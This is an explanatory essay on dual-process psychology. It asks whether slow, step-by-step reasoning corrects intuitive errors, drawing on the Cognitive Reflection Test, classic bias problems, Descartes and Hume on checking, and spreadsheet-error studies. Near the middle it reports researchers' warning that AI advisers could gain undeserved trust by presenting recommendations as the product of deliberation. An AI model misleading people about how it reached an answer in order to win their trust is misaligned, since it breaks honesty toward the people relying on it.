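# Does slow, step-by-step reasoning catch the errors of quick judgement? The dual-process evidence

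## Two kinds of thinking and the problems used to test them

In psychology, dual-process theories explain human judgement by the interplay of two kinds of thinking. Intuitive thinking is automatic and takes little effort. Most adults, for example, know what half of $100 is without working it out. Deliberate thinking takes effort and attention, as when somebody multiplies 17 by 258 or fills in a tax form. Psychologists also call the two kinds Type 1 and Type 2 thinking, or System 1 and System 2. Many people believe that reasoning step by step catches mistakes in quick answers, and dual-process theory is the usual scientific support for that belief.

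### What makes thinking intuitive or deliberate

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define an intuitive process as one that starts on its own when its trigger appears and makes minimal demands on working memory, the small mental store in which people hold and rearrange information for a few seconds. A deliberate process needs working memory because it involves supposing things. Someone who asks what would follow if a ball cost 10 cents has to keep that supposition apart from what they believe about the ball, an ability Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. Popular accounts describe intuition as fast, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and deliberation as slow, conscious, rule-following and correct. Evans and Stanovich treat these features as correlates, which often accompany one kind of thinking or the other but need not.

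Speed is one of those correlates, which matters because many of the experiments measure or restrict time. A person can deliberate quickly and carelessly, so a fast answer does not prove that intuition produced it. Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the published form of his Nobel lecture, recommends effort as the more useful sign. People have a limited supply of mental effort, so two effortful tasks disrupt each other, while an effortless task is little affected by a second one. For example, how well a driver keeps up a conversation shows how much attention the driving takes at that moment. Experimenters apply the same principle by having people remember a string of digits or a pattern of dots while solving a problem. They call the extra task a cognitive load, and if it worsens performance, the performance probably depended on deliberation.

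Intuitive thinking includes emotional reactions, perhaps some inborn routines, and skills practised until they become automatic. On Kahneman's account, a chess master who walks past a board and announces mate in three is thinking intuitively, and so is an experienced nurse who notices the first subtle signs of heart failure. Evans and Stanovich therefore describe equating intuition with error, and deliberation with correctness, as perhaps the most persistent fallacy about their theory.

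The distinction is ancient, but its use in the psychology of reasoning dates from the 1970s. In 1975 Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed that the reasons people gave for their answers to a logic puzzle were largely rationalisations of a choice that some other process had already made. Sloman (1996), in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, described one system that works by similarity and by what tends to occur together, and another that applies rules to symbols, and argued that the two can produce different answers to the same problem at the same time. The neutral labels System 1 and System 2 came from Stanovich, and later authors usually cite his 2000 article with Richard West for them. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, added attribute substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead. Kahneman's book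 *Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought the theory to a general readership in 2011. Evans and Stanovich have gone back to "Type 1" and "Type 2", because they think "System" wrongly suggests that each kind of thinking happens in a single part of the brain. Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of process.

### The corrective view

Researchers who accept the distinction disagree about how the two kinds of thinking interact. In Sloman's account, they run in parallel and each contributes an answer. Evans and Stanovich object that intuition is much faster, so under this account "the fast horse must wait for the slow horse to arrive", and that working memory is too limited to use on every judgement. Like Kahneman, they think that intuition supplies a default answer and that deliberation may or may not intervene.

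For problems with a tempting wrong answer, this yields the corrective view, the claim that sound answers come from deliberate thinking overriding a wrong intuition. It describes a sequence:

1. A wrong answer comes to mind easily. This answer is the lure.
2. The person notices that something may be wrong with the lure, or does not notice and gives it as the answer.
3. A person who has noticed then overrides the lure by working out a better answer, or tries to and fails.

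People can therefore go wrong in different ways. Somebody who never doubts the lure may know the necessary mathematics but not use it. Somebody else may doubt the lure but be unable to replace it because they lack rule knowledge, meaning the logical, mathematical or statistical rule that the problem needs. (Stanovich calls this "mindware", which, as *A Taxonomy of Bias* quotes him, also covers procedures and strategies that a person can retrieve from memory.) Kahneman attributes much of the error to a failure to notice, and describes the monitoring of intuitive judgements as "normally lax". He adds that when people do notice that they have misjudged the weight of some piece of evidence, they usually adjust too little from their first impression.

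In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argues that the evidence does not support the corrective view's assumption that intuition cannot produce the correct answer when a lure conflicts with a logical or mathematical rule. On that assumption, anyone who answers such a problem correctly must have deliberated. The corrective view does accept that intuition is often right elsewhere, since nobody needs to deliberate about 2 + 2. If De Neys is right, some people who answer correctly despite a lure had no error to correct.

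### The bat and the ball

In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball.

Almost everyone feels drawn to 10 cents. Kahneman's explanation is that the total splits easily into a dollar and a dime, and a dime is a believable price for a ball. To solve the problem properly, let *b* be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, and the two prices have to add up to 1.10:

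*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10

2*b* = 0.10

*b* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Ruling out the lure, 10 cents, takes less work than finding the correct answer. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, which is too much. If the bat cost $1.00 instead, the total would be right, but the bat would cost only 90 cents more than the ball.

This gap between solving and checking makes the problem a good illustration of the corrective view, because anyone who can subtract can catch the mistake. Frederick (2005) says in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* that catching it amounts to solving the problem, since nearly everyone who avoids answering 10 cents answers 5. Yet Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong.

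Frederick gives several reasons for thinking that the lure comes to mind first, even for people who end up right. Some respondents had crossed out 10 cents in the margin and written 5 cents beside it, and none had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, estimating that 92 percent of others would solve it, while people who answered 5 cents estimated 62 percent. And respondents did far better on a similar problem with less convenient numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel (the bagel costs 12 cents). Their better performance on this problem is good evidence that the algebra is not the main obstacle. The crossed-out answers are weaker evidence that the lure comes first, because a person who thought of 5 cents straight away would have had nothing to cross out.

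Frederick combined the bat-and-ball problem with two similar items to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In one, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The lure is 100 minutes, but the answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes regardless of how many are running. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The lure is day 24, but the answer is day 47, because the patch doubles from half the lake to all of it on the last day.

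Psychologists call these conflict problems, because the lure and the correct answer differ. A small change of wording removes the conflict: if the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, then 10 cents is correct. Researchers use such no-conflict versions as a baseline. If people who give the lure are slower or less confident on the conflict version than on the no-conflict version, they may have sensed that something was wrong. Researchers call such signs conflict detection.

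### Other problems with a lure

De Neys uses a problem about two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. Many people prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles, but it gives a 9% chance of winning, while the small tray gives 10%. If the trays held equal numbers of white marbles, counting the red ones would give the right choice.

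Base-rate problems set a vivid description against information about how common something is. In one example Kahneman discusses, graduate students judged what a man called Tom W. was likely to be studying. His description fitted the stereotype of a library science student, but very few students take library science, and hardly any of the respondents seem to have allowed for that. Ignoring how few students take a subject can make it seem more likely than it is. Suppose a university has 100 library science students and 2,000 business students, and the description fits 60 percent of the library science students and 10 percent of the business students. It then fits 60 library science students and 200 business students, so a student who matches it is more than three times as likely to be studying business.

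The Linda problem comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 percent chose the second option. This is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability of two things together, P(A and B), can never exceed the probability of either one alone. Linda's description resembles that of a feminist, and respondents seem to have judged resemblance instead of probability.

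In syllogism problems, the lure is a believable conclusion. One example is this argument: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. Evans and Stanovich report that 71 percent of participants across three experiments accepted it as valid. The conclusion is true in real life, but it does not follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and cheap cigarettes existed but addicted nobody, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich people.

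The Wason card task uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, D, 3 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 3, the symbols in the rule. Only about 10 percent make the correct choice, which is the A and the 7. An A with some other number behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with an A behind it. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, because other letters can also have a 3 behind them under the rule.

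### Four claims about stopping to think

The advice to slow down and reason runs together several claims that need separate evidence:

- People who tend to reflect make fewer errors.
- Hurrying people adds errors.
- Giving people extra time removes errors.
- Working through explicit steps removes errors.

It is easy to slide down this list, and each move needs an argument. Reflective people may also know more mathematics, so their better scores do not show that reflection did the work, or that an unreflective person would improve by imitating them. Hurrying somebody may stop them from reading the question properly or from finishing a sum they would have got right. That would show that people need a certain amount of time, but it leaves open whether anything beyond that amount helps. (A runner who goes without water slows down, and a runner who has had enough does not speed up by drinking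 more.)

Taking extra time is also different from writing out explicit steps. A person can spend several minutes becoming more attached to their first answer, and a written step can itself be the mistake, as with "1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10" in the bat-and-ball problem. Tversky and Kahneman came close to testing the effect of explicit steps with the Linda problem. They showed 58 students two written arguments and asked which was more convincing. One explained that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other appealed to Linda's resemblance to a feminist. Although the first argument was valid, 65 percent preferred the second.

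### Why the problems need an agreed right answer

Testing these claims requires a way to count errors. A change of answer after thinking is a correction only if the old answer was wrong and the new one is right. Psychologists have also applied dual-process theory to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five. De Neys notes that in several older studies people who accepted the sacrifice took longer to answer. Even if deliberation produced their answer, that would not show that it had corrected a mistake, because there is no agreement on which answer is correct.

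Some reasoning problems can be read in a way that makes the popular answer correct. A student might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, and then the popular answer breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman had 119 new respondents rate the probability of each statement separately, so that they had no reason to read the statements as alternatives, and 82 percent still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When they changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the share fell to 57 percent. People still make the error when the question is clearer, then, but how common it appears depends on the wording. The marble and bat-and-ball problems are much less open to this kind of dispute.

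Researchers choose these problems because the lure and the rule disagree, so a 50 percent error rate on the bat and ball problem does not show how often intuition fails in ordinary life. Evans and Stanovich distinguish benign environments, which contain useful cues that people have had plenty of practice with, from hostile ones, where such cues are missing or where someone else has arranged them for their own advantage, as supermarkets do with their floor space. A page of puzzles with strong lures is an extremely hostile environment, and it is where deliberate thinking has the best chance of showing a benefit.

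## Why working in steps could expose errors, and what limits it

Even on a puzzle with a strong lure, a person has to do something useful with the extra time. Suppose a shop raises the price of a $100 jacket by 20 percent and later cuts it by 20 percent. The lure is $100, because the rise and the cut seem to cancel out. Somebody working in steps might write:

1. 20 percent of $100 is $20, so the price rises to $120.
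2. 20 percent of $120 is $24.
3. $120 − $24 = $96.

Someone who doubts the quick answer can only ask whether $100 feels right, but a reader can check each of the three claims in the written version separately. Writing step 2 also requires deciding what the second 20 percent is a percentage of, and the wrong answer comes from never making that decision. Once $120 is written down, nobody has to remember it while working out the $24.

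### Descartes and Hume on checking

René Descartes gave an early and detailed version of this argument in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* (translated by Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach in 1954), which he never finished. He probably wrote it in the 1620s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Method*. His method is to reduce a complicated question to simpler ones until he reaches something he cannot doubt, then work back up through the same steps. He calls the grasp of such a simple truth "intuition", meaning a conception formed with full attention, "so easy and distinct as to leave no room for doubt", rather than a hunch. For example, to see that 2 and 2 come to the same as 3 and 1, a person has to see that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 1 = 4, and that the conclusion follows from these two.

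Splitting a problem can also make it easier to solve. Descartes considers a series in which each number is the same multiple of the one before. Suppose the first number is 3 and the fifth is 48. The three numbers in between are easier to find by starting with the middle one. It is the square root of 3 × 48, which is 12. The same method then gives 6 between 3 and 12, and 24 between 12 and 48.

Descartes points out that following a long argument depends on memory. A person can know that the last link of a chain connects to the first without seeing all the links at once, but only by going along them in turn and remembering that each one joined the next. He warns that people in a hurry skip links, and that "the least oversight immediately breaks the chain". He therefore recommends surveying every part of the problem in order, which he calls enumeration, and going through the whole argument repeatedly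 until hardly any of it rests on memory. He also recommends writing down, in short symbols, anything that does not need immediate attention.

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume points out that the person checking the reasoning is fallible too. He grants that the rules of arithmetic are infallible, but people misapply them, so how far they should trust a proof depends on how often they have got such things right before. Mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, and even more confident when their friends approve of it. Merchants rely less on the accountant's skill than on how the accounts are set out (Hume presumably has double-entry bookkeeping in mind, in which two sets of entries have to balance). Hume argues that if every single addition were certain, a long sum would be too, because it consists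 only of additions. Since nobody is certain of a long sum, he concludes that no single addition is quite certain either.

Hume then argues that a judgement about one's own reliability may also be wrong, so it needs a check, and that check needs another. Each new doubt lowers confidence, and he concludes that people who followed the rules of logic would end up believing nothing. This doesn't follow, because the doubts may shrink. If they take away 10 percent, then 1 percent, then 0.1 percent and so on, about 89 percent of the original confidence remains, however long the series. Hume didn't expect anyone to lose all belief. He thought that after a check or two the reasoning becomes strained and stops influencing what people believe, which he took as a sign that belief owes more to feeling than to reasoning. But his more modest point still holds, that every check has its own error rate.

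### The arithmetic of a ten-step argument

Take an argument with ten steps, all of which must be right, and suppose that a person gets each step right 97 percent of the time. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

A person who rarely makes a mistake in any one step therefore gets about 75 percent of such arguments right. If that person's hunches on the same questions are right 80 percent of the time, they would do better to rely on the hunches.

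If a check repairs 60 percent of the faulty steps, it fixes 18 of the 30 faulty steps in every 1,000, leaving 12. Each step is then right 98.8 percent of the time, and the whole ten-step argument succeeds 89 percent of the time (0.988¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

But people who check their work sometimes change a step that was right. If they also spoil 1 percent of the correct steps, they ruin about 10 of the 970, more than half as many as they repair. Each step is then right 97.8 percent of the time, and the argument succeeds 80 percent of the time.

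More generally, let *p* be the reliability of a step before checking, *c* the share of faulty steps that the check repairs, and *f* the share of sound steps that it spoils. After the check, a step is right with probability

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

This is greater than *p* only if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pf*

The check helps only if it repairs more steps than it spoils. If 97 percent of steps are right at first (*p*) and the check repairs 60 percent of the faulty ones (*c*), it stops helping once it spoils about 1.9 percent of the sound ones (*f*). More reliable people have less to gain. Suppose somebody gets 99 percent of steps right, and the check repairs 60 percent of faulty steps but spoils 1 percent of sound ones. It then repairs 6 steps in 1,000 and spoils about 10, so the chance of getting all ten steps right falls from 90 percent to 87. People have more to gain on problems with a strong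 lure, where first answers are often wrong. If half of first answers are wrong, even a check that repairs only 5 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 1 percent of the right ones is worth making.

Repeating a check never produces certainty if the check sometimes spoils sound steps. As faulty steps run out, there are fewer to repair and more sound ones to spoil, so the reliability of a step settles at *c*/(*c* + *f*), where the two balance. With *c* at 60 percent and *f* at 1 percent, that is 98.4 percent per step, or 85 percent for the ten-step argument.

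The 97 and 60 percent are realistic for at least one kind of work, building and checking spreadsheets, but the 1 percent for spoiled steps is only an illustration. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 967 people who built spreadsheets in 14 laboratory studies made errors in an average of 3.9 percent of cells. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting spreadsheets found 60 percent of the errors on average. They would still have had to fix those errors, so 60 percent is a generous repair rate. Auditors and other inspectors spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use and found errors in 94 percent of them.

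Real reasoning differs from the model in some ways. Mistakes are not always independent, because one misreading can ruin several steps. And an estimate, unlike a proof, can still be close to correct when one step is wrong. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, discuss the physicist Enrico Fermi's method of splitting an unknown quantity into parts and guessing each part. A guess that is too high for one part may offset a guess that is too low for another.

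### Errors that survive checking

The 60 percent is also an average over very different kinds of error. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rough detection rates of 85 to 99 percent for slips such as typing errors, 40 to 60 percent for wrong formulas, and about zero for mistakes in the overall model, such as leaving out something important. The gap was smaller in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), an experiment in which inspectors looked for 97 errors that people had made naturally. They found 69 percent of the errors in carrying out a plan and 48 percent of the errors in the plan itself.

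The jacket example shows why errors in the plan are harder to find. A person who thinks that both percentages refer to the original price will write 120 − 20 = 100. The subtraction is correct, so rereading it reveals no mistake, and starting again from the beginning gives $100 again. For this error *c* is zero, however many times the person checks. They lack rule knowledge, and going slowly doesn't help anyone apply a rule they don't know. Experiments are needed to find out how often missing knowledge explains people's errors.

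People also need some reason to look for a mistake. Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had people think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. They noticed 25 of their 56 errors, most often because a calculation had produced an extreme value, but a good lure is not extreme. Instructions to check each step removed nine errors, though people tended to follow them in a routine way. However, Panko describes a later study by Allwood, of students solving mathematical problems, in which checks made purely as a precaution often found errors that the students' suspicions had missed. A habit of checking might therefore catch a lure even when nothing about it seems wrong.

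A second attempt at a question can repeat the errors of the first. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. If the two guesses were equally good and their errors were unrelated, averaging them would halve the squared error. According to figures in *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014), averaging cut the squared error of the first guess by only about 8 percent when people guessed again immediately, and by about 18 percent in a separate group that guessed again three weeks later. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan, and averaging helped both immediately and after three weeks.

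Gomilsek and colleagues asked people to estimate facts about animals twice, such as how long a red fox lives. Depending on the instructions, only about 7 to 20 percent of second estimates fell on the opposite side of the truth from the first. Combining two people's estimates worked better than combining two from the same person, which fits Hume's remark that mathematicians gain more confidence in a proof from their friends' approval than from rechecking it themselves.

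A check is therefore most useful when it differs from the reasoning that produced the answer. In the bat-and-ball problem, working out the difference between the two prices shows that 10 cents is wrong, but splitting the total again would produce the same answer. People who stop to think also don't always use the time to check. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists justifying a response as one function of deliberation, and people can justify wrong answers too.

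### When working memory runs out

Some problems cannot be split into separate steps. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford et al., 2005) tested people on graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others, as when fertiliser helps a crop more in wet years, but only on some soils. To understand such a pattern, a person has to consider all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. According to UQ News (2005), the participants were 30 academics, and a typical comment on the four-variable problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

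Memory can fail on easier problems too, and the remaining steps may still look correct. Panko describes an experiment in which participants calculated the cost of building walls. The instructions said that a crew of two would work three eight-hour days on a wall, so the labour came to 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours. More than half of the errors were omissions, and in almost all of these, participants left out one of the three numbers. Someone who writes 3 × 8 = 24 has multiplied correctly, so to find the mistake they have to check the instructions for what is missing, which is the purpose of Descartes's enumeration.

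### Why people trust deliberation

People tend to think better of careful reasoners even when they are told that careful reasoning makes no difference to accuracy. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) ran 13 studies of this preference, 11 of them with human participants (more than 3,000 in all). Participants read short descriptions of people facing complex reasoning problems, such as one who follows their intuition with little time or effort and another who reflects deeply and spends a lot of both. Some descriptions also included the person's accuracy, which was either very high or very low. In most studies, participants rated from 0 to 10 how good each person was at reasoning, how smart the person was, and how far they would follow the person's advice.

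Participants preferred the deliberate thinker at every level of accuracy, even when a study gave both accurate people a score of 95 percent and both inaccurate people a score of 5 percent. In another study, participants could win £1 by betting on somebody to solve a problem, and 76.8 percent bet on the accurate deliberate thinker, against 21.6 percent on the accurate intuitive one. The preference held under a six-second deadline and a cognitive load, so it seems to be largely intuitive itself. ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 rated the same descriptions 240 times each and showed the same preference.

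These results do not show that deliberation is more accurate. The people described were invented, so the ratings could not be checked against real performance, and when two people both score 95 percent, accuracy is no reason to prefer one of them. The language models' agreement adds little evidence because, as De Neys and Raoelison suggest, the models probably learned the preference from human writing. The preference may still be sensible when accuracy is unknown, if people have learned from experience that careful work on hard problems goes better, but the evidence would then come from that experience, which the studies did not measure. De Neys and Raoelison warn that human or AI advisers could win undeserved trust by presenting their recommendations as the product of deliberation.

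## Comparing people who reflect more with people who reflect less

If reflection prevents errors, people who reflect more should make fewer of them. Most researchers who have tested this sort people by how many of the three CRT problems they solve. They take a low score as a sign that someone tends to accept the first answer that comes to mind.

### Scores on the CRT

Frederick collected scores from 3,428 people in 35 studies, starting in January 2003. Most were undergraduates in the American Midwest and Northeast, who earned $8 for a 45-minute questionnaire that also included choices about money, risk and waiting.

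| Where | People | Mean score (out of 3) | None right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 61 | 2.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton | 121 | 1.63 | 18% | 26% |
| Harvard | 51 | 1.43 | 20% | 20% |
| Michigan (Ann Arbor) | 1,267 | 1.18 | 31% | 14% |
| Michigan State | 118 | 0.79 | 49% | 6% |
| Toledo | 138 | 0.57 | 64% | 5% |
| All 35 studies | 3,428 | 1.24 | 33% | 17% |

The samples are too uneven to rank the universities (everyone in the Harvard group sang in a student choir), but scores differ widely between schools. The differences may have little to do with reflection, since MIT selects its students heavily for mathematical ability.

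Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, found similar scores in a much larger group, pooling 118 studies with 44,558 participants. Of the participants, 38 percent solved none of the three problems and 18 percent solved all of them. The bat-and-ball problem was the hardest, with 32 percent answering correctly, and the lily-pad problem was the easiest, with 48 percent.

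About 15 percent of the participants were in studies that paid for right answers, and payment made no significant difference to scores. This is weak evidence against the idea that people give the lure mainly because they can't be bothered to think. Brañas-Garza and colleagues did not know how much each study paid, and they compared different studies rather than people randomly assigned to be paid or not.

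### What the scores predict

Frederick compared people who solved none of the three problems with people who solved all three. Offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, 35 percent of low scorers and 60 percent of high scorers chose to wait. Taking the smaller sum means turning down interest of about 280 percent a year. Scores mattered less when the wait was longer. Offered $9 now or $100 in ten years, 40 percent of low scorers and 46 percent of high scorers chose to wait. Scores made no difference to whether people preferred a 30-minute massage in two weeks or a 45-minute one in November, and no reliable difference to whether they would have a tooth pulled today or in two weeks.

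Frederick tentatively suggests that a thoughtful person can find good reasons not to wait ten years for money, such as inflation or the risk of never being paid, but that a good reason to turn down an extra $400 for waiting a month is much harder to find.

High scorers also treated gains and losses more alike. Given a choice between $100 for certain and a 75 percent chance of $200, 19 percent of low scorers and 38 percent of high scorers gambled. When the same amounts were losses, 54 percent of low scorers and 31 percent of high scorers gambled. These are preferences, though, so wanting the money now is not a mistake in the way that answering 10 cents is.

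Other researchers have compared CRT scores with performance on problems that have an agreed answer. In 2011, Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Keith Stanovich combined 15 tasks on which people commonly show biases, and people with higher CRT scores did better overall, according to *A reflection on cognitive reflection* (Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić, 2020). *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) reports that the scores predicted performance independently of intelligence, executive functioning (roughly, the control of attention and impulses) and what people said about their own thinking style.

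An overall score can hide tasks on which the CRT does not predict performance. Erceg and colleagues gave several kinds of bias problem to 253 students in Zagreb. CRT scores correlated 0.30 with performance on base-rate problems and 0.28 with performance on Wason card tasks, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. They did not significantly predict who knew which of two causes of death is more common, or who avoided the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a slot machine is less likely to pay out because it has just done so.

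Both failures have plausible explanations. The students averaged about 4 out of 5 on the gambler's fallacy problems, which left little room for reflective people to do better. And someone can't work out by reflection that diabetes kills more people than homicide without already knowing roughly how common each is.

### Reflection, numeracy or general ability

The CRT consists of maths problems, so people may do well on it because they are good at maths. In Frederick's data, scores correlated 0.46 with results on the maths section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), 0.43 with a test of general cognitive ability, and only 0.22 with a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking. *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* pools earlier studies to examine whether cognitive reflection is a branch of general intelligence rather than a separate trait.

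Toplak, West and Stanovich provided the best evidence that the CRT measures something distinct when they found that it predicts performance on bias tasks even after allowing for intelligence. They interpreted low scores as a sign of "cognitive miserliness", an unwillingness to make the effort to go beyond the first answer. Frederick had another reason for thinking that the test measures more than maths. Men averaged 1.47 and women 1.03, and men still scored higher when he allowed for maths SAT scores. When women got a problem wrong, they were also more likely than men to give the lure. He suggested that men were more likely to reflect on their answers, although the women in his studies reported deliberating for longer.

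Arguments of this kind depend on how well researchers measure the abilities they are trying to rule out. If a numeracy test is short or covers only part of numeracy, controlling for its results removes only part of numeracy's influence. Erceg and colleagues point out that the CRT can then appear to add predictive power when it is only measuring the numeracy that the other test missed.

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, tested the numeracy explanation directly. They gave 252 online workers six problems in the style of the CRT, six ordinary maths problems chosen because they had a quick, tempting wrong answer, and twelve maths problems without one. They then used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate abilities are needed to explain who solves which problems. When they allowed the CRT-style problems to measure a separate ability, it correlated 0.90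 with the ability behind the maths problems, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

The lures did not improve prediction either. Attali and Bar-Hillel used a set of reasoning and choice tasks drawn largely from those Toplak and colleagues had used. Performance on this set correlated 0.52 with scores on five CRT-style problems and 0.52 with scores on five maths problems without lures. The comparison somewhat favoured the maths problems, because they were the best five of the twelve. In a second study, of people preparing for a graduate admissions test, the correlations were 0.54 for the CRT-style problems and 0.48 for the maths problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

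*Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) separated two parts of success on the CRT, avoiding the lure and then calculating correctly. According to Attali and Bar-Hillel's summary, the ability to avoid the lure did not significantly predict people's decisions once numerical ability was taken into account.

Erceg and colleagues found an even closer overlap when they compared a ten-problem version of the CRT with the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has no lures. One question on the numeracy test is how many times, on average, a five-sided die will show an odd number in 50 throws (the answer is 30). The two tests correlated at 0.93 after correction for measurement error. The numeracy test better predicted performance on base-rate problems, while the CRT was the better predictor for the Wason card tasks.

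Another result from Erceg and colleagues complicates the case for maths. They also gave the students syllogisms with believable but invalid conclusions. Students who did well on these tended to do well on several of the bias tasks, but the correlations nearly vanished after allowing for numeracy, falling from 0.33 to 0.01 for the base-rate problems. Skill at arithmetic does not easily explain this, since the syllogisms require no calculation. Erceg and colleagues suggest that all these tests partly measure a habit of working carefully. General ability could also explain the result, since verbal reasoning correlated about 0.8 with both the CRT and the numeracy test.

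There is therefore strong evidence that lures do not make the CRT a special kind of test. The evidence is much weaker on whether careful thinking matters, because ordinary maths problems also reward people who check. In Attali and Bar-Hillel's example, someone looking for the next prime number after 73 has to reject 75 and 77 before settling on 79. On the other side of the debate, Toplak and colleagues originally denied that the CRT's predictive power came from gaps in people's knowledge, but Stupple and colleagues quote a 2016 book in which the same three researchers accept that numeracy affects even the bat-and-ball problem.

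### How long right answers take

If people get these problems right by overriding the lure, right answers should take longer than the lure. Stupple and colleagues had 391 undergraduates at two English universities solve the CRT on computers, which recorded the time from the appearance of each problem to the submission of an answer. These are the median times, with the number of people who gave each kind of answer:

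| Problem | Right answer | Lure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 35 seconds (117) | 19 seconds (259) | 27 seconds (15) |
| Widgets | 29 seconds (119) | 24 seconds (209) | 34 seconds (63) |
| Lily pads | 28 seconds (163) | 25 seconds (179) | 51 seconds (49) |

On the bat-and-ball problem, correct answers took much longer than the tempting wrong answer, but on the other two problems the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who spent more time on the whole test tended to get more right, but the correlation was only 0.18, so time accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in scores. When Stupple and colleagues allowed for people's times on the other two problems, those who took longer on the lily-pad problem tended to score lower on the test as a whole.

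The lily-pad problem needs almost no calculation, and people who start calculating can spend a long time on the wrong approach. This may be why answers that were neither right nor the lure took 51 seconds. Stupple and colleagues call people who do this "cognitive wastrels", in contrast to cognitive misers.

Attali and Bar-Hillel found more consistently that right answers took longer. People gave the lure faster than the right answer on 10 of the 12 problems that had a lure. However, Attali and Bar-Hillel had picked six of those problems because wrong answers to them had been quick in earlier testing. The two exceptions were versions of the widget and lily-pad problems with different stories and numbers. Stupple and colleagues found no reliable difference on the same two types of problem. The bat-and-ball problem, which most discussions of the corrective view use as their example, may therefore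 be unusual even within the CRT.

### Why time is a poor sign of deliberation

Even a clear difference in response time would not show that people had switched from intuition to deliberation, because, as Ian Krajbich and colleagues pointed out in 2015, hard choices are slow under any process. Suppose somebody keeps a running tally of the evidence for two answers and responds as soon as one is 12 points ahead. If the evidence on an easy question favours one answer by 4 points a second, the person responds after 3 seconds. If the evidence on a hard question favours it by only 1 point a second, they respond after 12. The process is the same in both cases, but an observer who knew only the response times might conclude that the person had deliberated only on the hard question.

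People also differ in how fast they do the same thing. Stupple and colleagues list several reasons why people who take longer might not be more accurate. People who are good with numbers may calculate the right answer quickly. People who don't know the necessary rules may try hard but still give the intuitive wrong answer. Others may spend their time finding reasons for that answer instead of checking it.

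For that reason, Stupple and colleagues doubt that people who took 19 to 25 seconds to give the lure were simply avoiding effort. They may be right, but those times include reading the problem and typing the answer, so it is unclear how long people spent thinking.

The longer response times for correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are similarly ambiguous. They fit the corrective view, but someone who set up the equation immediately and never considered 10 cents would also be slow, because algebra takes longer than subtracting $1.00 from $1.10.

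### What people say while solving the problems

Having people think aloud is one way to tell these cases apart. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a blog post about research on the problem, gives examples from a study by Szaszi and colleagues. One person started by calling the price of the ball *x* and the price of the bat *x* plus 1. Another said 10 cents, then noticed that the prices would not add up. A third doubted 10 cents, went back over the problem and decided that 10 cents was right after all. Only the second person did what the corrective view describes.

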